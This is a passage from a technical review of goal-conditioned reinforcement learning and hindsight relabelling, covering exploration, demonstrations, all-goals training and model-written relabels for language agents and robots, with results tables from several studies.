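| Large maze | 29.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pushing an object around walls | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Opening three things in a kitchen | 11.72 | 0.67 | 2.84 |
| Stacking three blocks | 4.1 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 12.87 | 0.36 | 12.75 |

GCSL and HuGE share a learning rule, so the difference in their results comes from exploration. This is strong evidence that missing data caused GCSL's failures on these tasks. In the four-room task, every command was for a goal in one distant room, so GCSL received only difficult commands. Unlike contrastive learning, it made little progress with them. Torne and colleagues saw the reason on a similar floor with nine rooms. The policy generalised from the goals it had reached, so it walked straight towards the new goal and hit a wall.

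The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the human guidance, because HuGE also adds random exploration at the end of each rollout. On the four-room task, Torne and colleagues tested a version that returned to the least-visited states without human guidance. It finished an average of 0.13 from the goal, with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is consistent with three successful runs and one that ended almost a room away. Returning to rarely visited places and exploring from there seems to have provided most of the benefit in this small environment.

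Guidance probably matters more in tasks with several stages, but there it also includes more knowledge of the task. The hand-written measure for the kitchen favours opening the sliding cabinet first, then the microwave, and then the hinged cabinet. Torne and colleagues also recruited 109 non-experts to compare kitchen states, told them the three steps, and showed them a video of a successful attempt. The agent learned faster with 2,678 of their answers than with the program's answers. So HuGE needs someone who can recognise progress towards the requested goal, even if they can't perform the task.

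Adding noise to the answers slowed learning in the four-room task but didn't prevent success. The agent also succeeded, more slowly, when comparisons stopped before it had found the goal's room, because the distance estimates generalized to places nobody had compared. Torne and colleagues also trained two real robots, starting each policy from five imperfect demonstrations. One robot learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 comparisons, and the other learned to draw with 150.

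### Demonstrations as a source of goals

Demonstrations provide the missing rollouts directly. They are especially useful at bottlenecks, such as passing through a narrow doorway or grasping an object, which random movement seldom gets through. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (Ding, Phielipp and colleagues, 2019) points out that a single demonstration through a bottleneck can make a new region of goals reachable.

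The goalGAIL method also relabels the demonstrations. If an expert takes the fastest route from the window through the hall to the kitchen, the first part is also the fastest route to the hall. Each demonstration can therefore serve as an expert example of how to reach every place along the way. This depends on the expert taking direct routes, since a route with a detour would be a poor example of how to reach places that come after the detour.

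The agent then collects its own rollouts and learns from them with hindsight replay. A second network $D(a,s,g)$ learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent's reward for each step is

$$r = (1-\delta)\,\mathbf{1}[s' = g] + \delta \log D(a,s,g)$$

The first part rewards reaching the goal, and the second rewards acting like the expert. Ding and colleagues lower $\delta$ during training so that the agent can eventually outperform an imperfect expert. The network can also compare pairs of successive states instead of actions, so it can use demonstrations without recorded actions, such as those a person gives by moving the robot's arm by hand.

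Ding and colleagues report that demonstrations made learning much faster and that goalGAIL outperformed other imitation-learning methods. They gave the agent 20 demonstrations in each of four simulated tasks, with goals drawn uniformly from all achievable goals. The demonstrated goals therefore came from the same distribution as the requested ones, and someone had to know both what users might request and how to do it.

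*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents Cago, a method that uses demonstrations mainly to decide which goal to command next. The final state of a long demonstration is usually too hard for an untrained agent to reach, but the earlier states form a sequence of easier goals. Cago counts how often the agent has come close to each state in a demonstration. It finds the last state with a high enough count, for example 100, and draws the next goal from the states around it.

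Suppose a demonstration has 200 steps and the agent has often reached the states up to step 80. If the window extends 10% of the demonstration's length either way, the next goal comes from steps 60 to 100. The agent tries to reach that goal, then explores from there using a separate policy that imitates the demonstrations. As the agent visits later states more often, the window moves towards the end of the task. This is like commanding +36 to get examples of +40, except that the demonstration provides the direction in which to explore.

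Some earlier methods placed the agent partway through a demonstration and let it finish the task. Duan and colleagues note that this is impractical with real robots because physical conditions such as joint velocities and angular momentum are hard to reproduce. Their method, Cago, only needs to start each episode from a demonstration's initial state. It trains its main policy by reinforcement learning inside a learned model of the environment, with a reward based on the estimated number of steps to the goal. Duan and colleagues report that Cago learned faster and performed better than existing methods that learn from demonstrations.

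The visit count only roughly measures what the agent can do on request. It includes visits made while the agent was pursuing other goals, so frequent accidental visits would look like competence. The algorithm also looks for the last state with enough visits, so the window could jump to the end of a demonstration too early if the arm finishes near its starting position and moving an object barely changes the similarity score.

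### Learning about more goals from each rollout

Rollouts are easy to label when goals are places, because each rollout visited some places and not others. But when requests are reward functions, such as "move fast" or "save energy", every rollout fulfils each request to some degree. Relabelling by inverse reinforcement learning, an approach from 2020, assigns a rollout to the request it serves unusually well. For example, if a rollout scores 8 on a request where 20 is typical and 5 on one where 2 is typical, it is a better example of the second, despite the lower score. This can give good examples to a request the agent was never given, but it can't create a rollout that serves the request well. It also needs a way to score rollouts on every request.

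In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) use each rollout to train on every goal, so they don't have to choose a label for it. If an agent told to "walk to the supermarket" passes the dentist, the rollout is a success for the dentist and a failure for the office, and it may also include part of the route to the gym. Relabelled imitation would use this rollout only as a success for the dentist.

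Training on each goal separately is slow, so their method, LEO, changes the network. An ordinary goal-conditioned network takes a state and one goal and outputs a value for each action. LEO's network takes only the state and outputs a table of values for every goal and action. If $\mathbf{Q}$ is this table and $\mathbf{R}(s')$ lists each goal's reward in the next state, a single update moves the values for all goals towards

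$$\mathbf{R}(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbf{Q}(s', a')$$

where the maximum is separate for each goal. With 512 goals, training was only 34% slower than training on one goal per step. Relabelling every step with each goal in turn was 264 times slower than LEO.

LEO's drawback is that its network has to divide its capacity among all the goals, even though the agent pursues only one at a time. In Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, LEO did well on many hard goals but did worse than simpler methods on some easy ones. Matthews and colleagues therefore combined it with an ordinary goal-conditioned network. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two networks' values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO's.

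The goal of holding one piece of coal, in the simpler version of the game, shows how all-goals training improves the data the agent collects. LEO uses rollouts collected under other commands to learn roughly how to get coal. When the agent is then commanded to get coal, it sometimes succeeds, and the ordinary network learns a better policy from those successes. Without LEO, the ordinary network didn't learn this goal.

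After a billion steps, again in the simpler version, the combined agent's success rate still rounded to zero on 28 of the 136 goals. One of these was holding a piece of iron. Mining iron requires standing next to it and having a stone pickaxe, and when given those goals separately, the agent reached iron 95% of the time and made the pickaxe 91% of the time. If no recorded step earns a goal's reward, the agent has no example of success to learn from, however many times it updates that goal's value.

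In the full game, the agent held exactly two arrows in 81% of attempts and exactly four in 69%. It held exactly one or three in only 1%, presumably because the game makes arrows in pairs. Ordinary behaviour can therefore fulfil two goals at very different rates even when their descriptions are almost the same.

LEO requires a finite list of goals and an automatic check for each, so someone has to anticipate what users might request, though not how to achieve it. Matthews and colleagues commanded only goals that the agent had already achieved at least once. When they removed this restriction in the full game, every method did worse, but LEO's advantage grew, because it can learn from a rollout even if the agent can't achieve the commanded goal.

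### Effort spent on goals that nobody requests

If users request only one of a hundred goals, an agent that commands all of them equally often devotes 99% of its rollouts to goals nobody requests. Torne and colleagues make this objection to exploration that only seeks novelty. In their experiment on a nine-room floor, the agent started in the middle and the requested goals were in one neighbouring room. The unguided version visited all the rooms before succeeding, while the guided version found the right one much sooner. In a large environment, the wasted exploration could make the task impractical.

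Pong and colleagues have their policy explore widely because they don't assume that anyone knows during training what users will request. That is a good reason for a general-purpose robot, but not for one whose users have already said what they want. A better reason to explore widely is that goals nobody requests can be steps towards the requested ones.

Matthews and colleagues trained agents on random subsets of the Craftax goals. Adding goals reduced the average success rate of PPO, which trains only on the commanded goal. But success at making a stone pickaxe increased with the number of goals, probably because pursuing some of the added goals led the agent towards the materials and tools it needed.

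Agents can still explore broadly when they are commanded to reach only the requested goal. Liu and colleagues saw their agents flip the box's lid over and push the block far away in a random direction, although neither action directly helped them reach that goal. When the researchers moved the object by up to 5 cm along each axis in tests, these agents outperformed those trained on a range of goals in three of four comparisons. The researchers suggest that the agents coped better because they had already encountered more unusual states.

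## Language agents and robots that start from pretrained models

Unlike most of the agents described so far, current language agents and robot policies usually start from a network pretrained to predict large amounts of text, images or recorded robot actions. Many then imitate demonstrations of related tasks. When these agents later collect their own rollouts, even the failed ones tend to look like attempts at something, and descriptions of them are more likely to resemble real requests.

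In the ten-character typing task, random typing gets each character right with probability 1/30. Suppose, as an invented example, that pretraining raised this to 0.3. The agent would still type the whole string only once in about 170,000 attempts, so 10,000 rollouts would probably contain no example. If pretraining raised it to 0.7 instead, the agent would succeed about once in 35 attempts, and 10,000 rollouts would contain about 280 examples. Pretraining can therefore turn a missing intent into a common one, but the effect depends steeply on how accurate the agent's initial guesses are and how many the task needs.

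Pretraining helps these agents in roughly the way that plausible rollouts helped ADEL, which learned almost nothing without them. It also helps the policy generalise between instructions, because a language model already represents "mug" and "cup" similarly. An agent may improve after relabelling because of better coverage or better generalisation, and experiments that hold the pretraining fixed can't separate the two.

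### How many failures a model can relabel

The share of failures that a labelling model can describe as successes at something else is a rough measure of how purposeful the first rollouts are. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) collected 3,000 failed rollouts on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, using GPT-3.5-turbo as a deliberately weak agent. The relabelling procedure accepted a new request for 71.5% of them, but for only 21.5% of those in which the agent had repeated one action at least three times.

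*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar share for a simulated robot arm told to close a microwave. The robot never succeeded at first, but relabelling made nearly 80% of its groups of attempts usable for training. These figures show that a model could find something to describe in most failures, but not that the descriptions resemble what users ask for.

Instruction backtranslation, a method for training language models to follow instructions, avoids using the policy's own rollouts. A model reads a human-written passage and writes a request that the passage would answer well, and the language model then trains on the pair. As in hindsight relabelling, the request is written to fit an existing output, but here the output comes from a person, so the model can learn from answers it couldn't yet have produced. The range of requests in the training data then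 depends on what people have written, which also differs from what users request. The method is harder to apply to agents, since people publish far more finished text than recordings of every click or arm movement in a task.

### Labelling every goal in a rollout

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces hindsight supervised learning (HSL) for language agents. The main test is ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where the agent types commands such as "go to microwave 1" and has 40 steps to complete a request. The agent is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the labelling model is a Llama with 70 billion.

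1. The agent first imitates demonstrations of correct behaviour.
2. It then attempts 18 requests from the training set.
3. The labelling model reads each rollout and lists every goal that the agent fulfilled, choosing from six templates such as "put a clean [object] in [receptacle]". Each goal becomes a separate example, which ends at the step that fulfilled it. If there are no such goals, the rollout is of no use and the algorithm discards it.
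4. In a second query, the labelling model marks each action as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal.
5. The examples go into a store that holds the latest 100. The agent trains on a mixture of these and the original demonstrations, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and returns to step 2.

In one rollout, the agent was asked to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It instead took a mug from the coffee machine and put it in the fridge, so the rollout became an example of putting a mug in the fridge.

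GCSL would imitate every action in such a rollout. HSL leaves the irrelevant actions in the history that the agent reads, but doesn't train it to repeat them. If $z_t$ is 1 for a relevant action and 0 otherwise, the loss for one example with the new instruction $I'$ is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t \log \pi(a_t \mid \text{history}_t, I')$$

HSL also draws some examples more often than others. An example with $n$ relevant actions out of $T$ gets the weight

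$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{0.8} n$$

A rollout with six actions, all relevant, has a weight of 6. If those six actions are scattered among 20, the weight is about 2.3, and a direct rollout with two actions has a weight of 2. The formula therefore gives more weight to long tasks that the agent performed without detours.

Li and colleagues derive both techniques from an upper bound on how far the trained agent's actions differ from an expert's. Apart from a term for the demonstrations, the bound is

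$$2(T-1)\left(\kappa\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}L_H} + \delta_E\right)$$

where $L_H$ is the imitation error on relabelled data. The coverage ratio $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which an expert visits some combination of situation and instruction more often than the relabelled data do. The term $\delta_E$ measures how much the relabelled actions differ from an expert's. Weighting is meant to lower $\kappa$, and masking irrelevant actions is meant to lower $\delta_E$, so the bound treats missing data and bad examples as separate problems.

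The proof assumes that $\kappa$ is finite, which rules out missing intents. The bound is also loose. With 40 steps, $2(T-1)$ is 78, and the difference being bounded can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if $\delta_E$ is below about 0.013.

### Gains over demonstrations

Li and colleagues also tested HSL on PlanCraft, where the agent crafts items as in Minecraft, and WebShop, where it buys a product that matches a description. In the table, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the agent to prefer demonstrations to its own failures, and self-imitation trains it on its own successful rollouts. The ALFWorld and WebShop figures for trained agents are averages over three runs, and the others come from single runs.

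| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | PlanCraft | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 79.5% | 75.9% | 70.0% | 62.6 |
| Demonstrations and HSL | 93.6% | 96.3% | 75.1% | 66.5 |
| DPO | 84.5% | 81.1% | 71.3% | 69.3 |
| DPO and HSL | 92.9% | 95.3% | 75.4% | 70.3 |
| Self-imitation | 69.1% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 62.8 |
| Labelling model acting as the agent | 33.6% | 20.9% | 59.2% | 48.4 |

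The last row makes it unlikely that the small agent simply picked up the larger model's skill at the task. The labelling model performed poorly in ALFWorld when it chose the actions, but it could tell afterwards what another agent had done. When Li and colleagues instead had it produce extra demonstrations for the agent to imitate, the agent did little better than with the original demonstrations alone.

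The gains were largest in ALFWorld, where a rollout can fulfil several goals before it ends. In WebShop, each episode ends with a single purchase, so relabelling yields at most one example per episode.

Single-run ablations on ALFWorld show which parts of the method mattered.

| Training | 800 demonstrations, familiar rooms | 800 demonstrations, new rooms | Over 3,200, familiar rooms | Over 3,200, new rooms |
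|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | 62.9% | 55.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% |
| HSL | 85.0% | 83.6% | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| HSL without masking | 62.9% | 58.2% | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| HSL without weighting | 82.1% | 80.0% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| Only the final goals of failed rollouts | 79.3% | 67.9% | 75.7% | 70.2% |

With 800 demonstrations, removing the mask eliminated almost all the benefit of relabelling. Coverage stayed the same because the labelling model still found the goals. Li and colleagues suggest that a weaker agent often moves back and forth uselessly, such as by visiting the same cupboard repeatedly, and that imitation then copies this behaviour. The problem is the poor route, and it persists in an agent that starts from a pretrained model.

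The last row is the version most similar to GCSL. With the full set of demonstrations, it did worse than no relabelling. Li and colleagues point out that a better agent produces fewer failures to relabel. That explains why this version gained little from extra demonstrations, but not why it did worse than no relabelling. Perhaps the few remaining failures were poor examples that the agent saw too often.

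### Checking whether a label is true

Li and colleagues checked by hand 200 examples that the labelling model had relabelled, and found that 180 were correct. In one of the errors, the model gave the label "put a cool tomato in fridge" to an example in which the agent had cooled a tomato using the fridge but still held it at the end. An agent that imitates this example learns to stop one step too early. If such errors tend to overstate what the agent achieved, collecting more examples won't average them out.

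AgentHER uses a stricter procedure. It first discards rollouts with major faults, such as invented observations, and lists what the agent found in the rest, so that the new request refers to facts. GPT-4o-mini then writes the request, with up to three attempts, and Qwen2.5-72B checks it. The request counts as valid if the observations in the rollout support every claim it implies and two separate models are sufficiently confident that the rollout fulfils it.

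The published algorithm doesn't fully enforce this definition. If no attempt passes both models, it can keep a request that the first model scored slightly below the threshold, without checking it with the second model.

Three annotators rated a sample of relabelled pairs from WebArena. They judged 97.1% of the 137 pairs accepted by both models to be valid, compared with 94.1% of the 169 accepted by the first model alone. If the smaller group is a subset of the larger, as the sample sizes suggest, the second model removed about six invalid pairs and 26 valid ones. That could be reasonable when failures are easy to collect, but it reduces coverage.

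An example that Ding presents as a success shows what such checks can miss. The user wanted a list of open issues in a software project that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent retrieved 11 open issues, found that eight had been updated recently, and concluded that none was stale. The other three were presumably the ones the user wanted. The pipeline recorded that no issue met the user's condition and rewrote the request as "list all open issues assigned to me", with labels and dates. Both models accepted the rewritten request with high confidence. The data needed to answer it appeared during the rollout, but the agent's final summary covers only eight of the 11 issues.

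In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) have a model summarise a failed rollout and write a task that the observed behaviour would have completed. They test this task by having the agent attempt it from the start, and a grader decides whether the agent succeeded. About half of the failures became successes this way.

A rerun tests whether the agent can produce the behaviour on request, as well as whether the label is true. A correct label could therefore fail if the original rollout was lucky, or if the agent produces the behaviour only when it misunderstands a different request.

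The estimate that relabelling converts half of the failures into successes is approximate. Converting half would raise an even mix of successes and failures to 75% successes, but Kirtania and colleagues also report that relabelling raised it to about 66%. They had only 20 to 30 training tasks per benchmark.

### Whether correct labels explain the gains

Ding trained several models on relabelled failures and tested them on 200 WebArena tasks separate from the 612 used to collect rollouts. The results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, include two informative controls.

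| Training data | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 8.2% |
| Failures under their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Failures with random requests | 20.4% |
| Relabelled failures, imitation only | 24.0% |
| Relabelled failures, full method | 26.5% |

The full method beat training on successes by 8.7 percentage points. Random requests provided 2.6 of those points, so almost a third of the gain may not depend on correct labels. An agent can learn how to operate a website from a rollout even if the request attached to it makes no sense. The remaining points are evidence that good labels help, although one percentage point is only two tasks.

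The full method also uses DPO to make each rollout more probable under its new request than under the original one. The failed rollout therefore serves as a negative example for the original request, somewhat as in GCSL-NF, the variant with negative feedback. Adding DPO raised the score by 2.5 points over imitation alone.

GPT-3.5-turbo collected the rollouts for these results, so the trained model wasn't learning from its own behaviour. Ding then ran two more rounds on failures from the newly trained agents, which raised success to 27.9% and then 28.2%. The share of failures the pipeline could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66.0%. Ding suggests that a more capable agent leaves failures that are harder to relabel.

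BREW turns rollouts into written advice, such as how to export a document, which the agent looks up during later tasks. The agent's parameters don't change. The table shows the effect of relabelling when BREW uses its best method for refining the advice.

| Benchmark | No advice | Advice without relabelling | Advice with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (using desktop software) | 53.3% | 56.8% | 61.7% |
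| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 56.6% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 44.3% | 46.8% | 48.5% |

Kirtania and colleagues attribute the gain to the kind of advice each rollout produces. A failure produces a warning about what not to do, while similar behaviour on a task it completes produces instructions to follow. However, relabelling also requires extra runs of the agent and about 40% more model calls while building the advice, so some of the benefit may come from the extra experience. A comparison with the same number of additional runs on ordinary tasks would test this.

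### Progress on a task the robot has never completed

The robots in *Learning from Hindsight* start from a vision-language-action model, a pretrained network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. They learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes several attempts at an instruction and compares their rewards. In its simplest form, attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

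$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

and training makes its actions more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the robot learns nothing.

Learning from Hindsight (LfH) relabels one failed attempt from the group with a new instruction. The labelling model then scores every attempt in the group against that instruction, giving a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1. Attempts that didn't fulfil it serve as negative examples, which imitation learning on relabelled attempts lacks. The robot trains on the original and relabelled groups together.

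The robot collected these rollouts under a different instruction, so the method adjusts each update by the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, g')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t, g)}$$

where $o_t$ is the camera image, $g$ the commanded instruction and $g'$ the new one. An exact correction would multiply these ratios over all the steps so far. Their median product was $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$, which makes the exact version useless in practice, and it performed worse than GRPO without relabelling. LfH uses only the current step's ratio, at the cost of some bias.

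In the microwave task, the policy started at 0% and stayed there with GRPO alone. With relabelling, it reached 60% after 60 training steps and eventually 94%. The target was to close the microwave door, but the relabelled instructions included "Put the mug inside the microwave" and "Pull the microwave door open".

On a real robot arm, the researchers first trained the model on 20 demonstrations of each of nine tasks. These included moving a green container to other places, but none involved putting anything in a bowl. The resulting model never succeeded when told to put the container in the bowl, and it often picked up a roll of tape regardless of the instruction. After 160 rollouts, it succeeded 56% of the time with LfH and 22% with GRPO alone. The researchers trained only one policy with each method, so chance may account for part of the difference.

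Several controls support the claim that the relabelled tasks helped with the target task.

- When the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups in the microwave task but kept the rollouts, rewards and advantages, success fell from 94% to 0%.
- In other simulated tasks, paraphrasing the original instruction, having the model regrade the original task, or assigning random rewards each gave little improvement over GRPO.
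- Taking more training steps on the same rollouts didn't close the gap either.

Together, these results suggest that the instruction has to match the behaviour to produce the gain. Varied wording or reward differences within a group are unlikely to explain it on their own.

The researchers do not establish how the progress transfers, but they suggest that the policy learns about objects and actions that the tasks share and then combines them, which would be compositional generalisation. Relabelling may instead teach the policy to tell instructions apart. In the microwave task, the robot initially handled the mug when told to close the door, but stopped doing so as its success rate rose. Once the policy connects the mug with instructions that mention it, it may try other actions when told to close the door. The robot also received rewards for the target task throughout, so relabelling may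 have needed to produce only the first few successes.

Relabelled imitation did badly in the same setting. The researchers adapted an earlier method that imitates relabelled rollouts with a contrastive loss, and on one group of simulated tasks it reached 1.5% after 20 steps, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for LfH. In this comparison, a pretrained policy and model-written labels weren't enough to make imitation work, though a different implementation might have done better.

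LfH also depends on varied failures. It worked best with a moderate amount of noise in the robot's actions, because too little noise limited exploration and too much made the rollouts incoherent. The labelling model sometimes described events that hadn't happened. After one attempt to put a wine bottle in a bowl, it described the robot as pouring the contents into the bowl. Letting the model label a rollout as uncertain, or as containing nothing meaningful, improved the results.

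### Adapting to a picture of the goal

*Act2Goal* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses imitation without reward. The intent is a picture of the desired arrangement of objects. A pretrained video model, further trained on demonstrations, generates images of the steps between the current scene and that picture. A second network turns these images into robot movements.

When the robot encounters an unfamiliar task, it attempts it and saves each short sequence of movements. It relabels each sequence with its final camera image as the goal, then trains on these examples by imitation, updating only a small set of added parameters. It then deletes the saved sequences and repeats the process. A person may have to reset the scene, but nobody judges the attempts. Zhou and colleagues report that success on challenging tasks outside the training data rose from 30% to 90% within minutes.

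This is relabelled imitation, and the gain is large. But the policy already succeeded in about three in ten attempts, so its behaviour already included the requested outcome. The labels also describe only what the robot achieved a moment later. Ghosh and colleagues found that limiting labels to nearby states made GCSL perform worse. Here the video model supplies the longer route, so the policy may only need to learn how to get from one image to the next with unfamiliar objects. If the video model generated a wrong route, these short labels would do little to correct it.

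### How relabelled tasks differ from requests

Li and colleagues measured this most directly by comparing the types of goals in the relabelled data, for the agent trained on 800 demonstrations, with those in the benchmark's demonstrations. Requests to put one object somewhere and requests to put two objects there were about equally common in the demonstrations, but one-object requests were twice as common as two-object requests in the relabelled data. An agent has to place one object before it can place two, so every attempt at the harder task can produce an example of the easier one.

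Requests to examine an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the labels. The agent seldom fulfils this goal by accident, because it has to be holding the object when it turns on the lamp. It succeeded on every request to put one object somewhere and on more than 80% of those that involved cleaning, heating or cooling, but on only about 55% of requests to examine something. It also did clearly worse at placing two objects than at placing one.

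Poor coverage would produce this pattern, but examining was also the rarest request in the demonstrations, so the labels may not be the only cause. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting doesn't fully correct the distribution and that the agent needs more varied exploration. With more than 3,200 demonstrations, the agent was nearly perfect on every type of request. ALFWorld is also a favourable case, because the labelling model has a list of the possible requests and can't label a rollout with a task outside it.

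When the labelling model writes requests freely, it can make a task easier by leaving out the condition that the agent failed to meet. In one of AgentHER's examples, the user asked for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu, open after 9 pm on Sundays. The rewritten request was for the best-rated Italian restaurant there with a vegan menu. The rollout can teach the agent how to search for restaurants, but not what to do about the two missing conditions. Ding instructs the model to match the original request's complexity, but the model can only include conditions that the rollout fulfilled. In about 31% of the WebArena failures, the agent violated a condition of this kind.

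Ding also grouped the goals into 18 types by meaning. The relabelled requests included 14 of these types, while the requests the collecting agent fulfilled included 11. This suggests that relabelling broadens the data, but a larger sample would usually include more types anyway, and there were 2,144 relabelled requests and only 500 successes. Four types were missing from both. The comparison also doesn't show how closely the relabelled requests match the 200 test tasks.

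Researchers could measure how much easier relabelled tasks are by having the same agent attempt each original request and its rewritten version several times. BREW provides part of this comparison. Its agent had failed every original task in the relabelled group, and it completed about half of the rewritten ones. The agent might also have completed some of the original tasks on a second attempt, so the difference in difficulty is probably smaller than these figures suggest.
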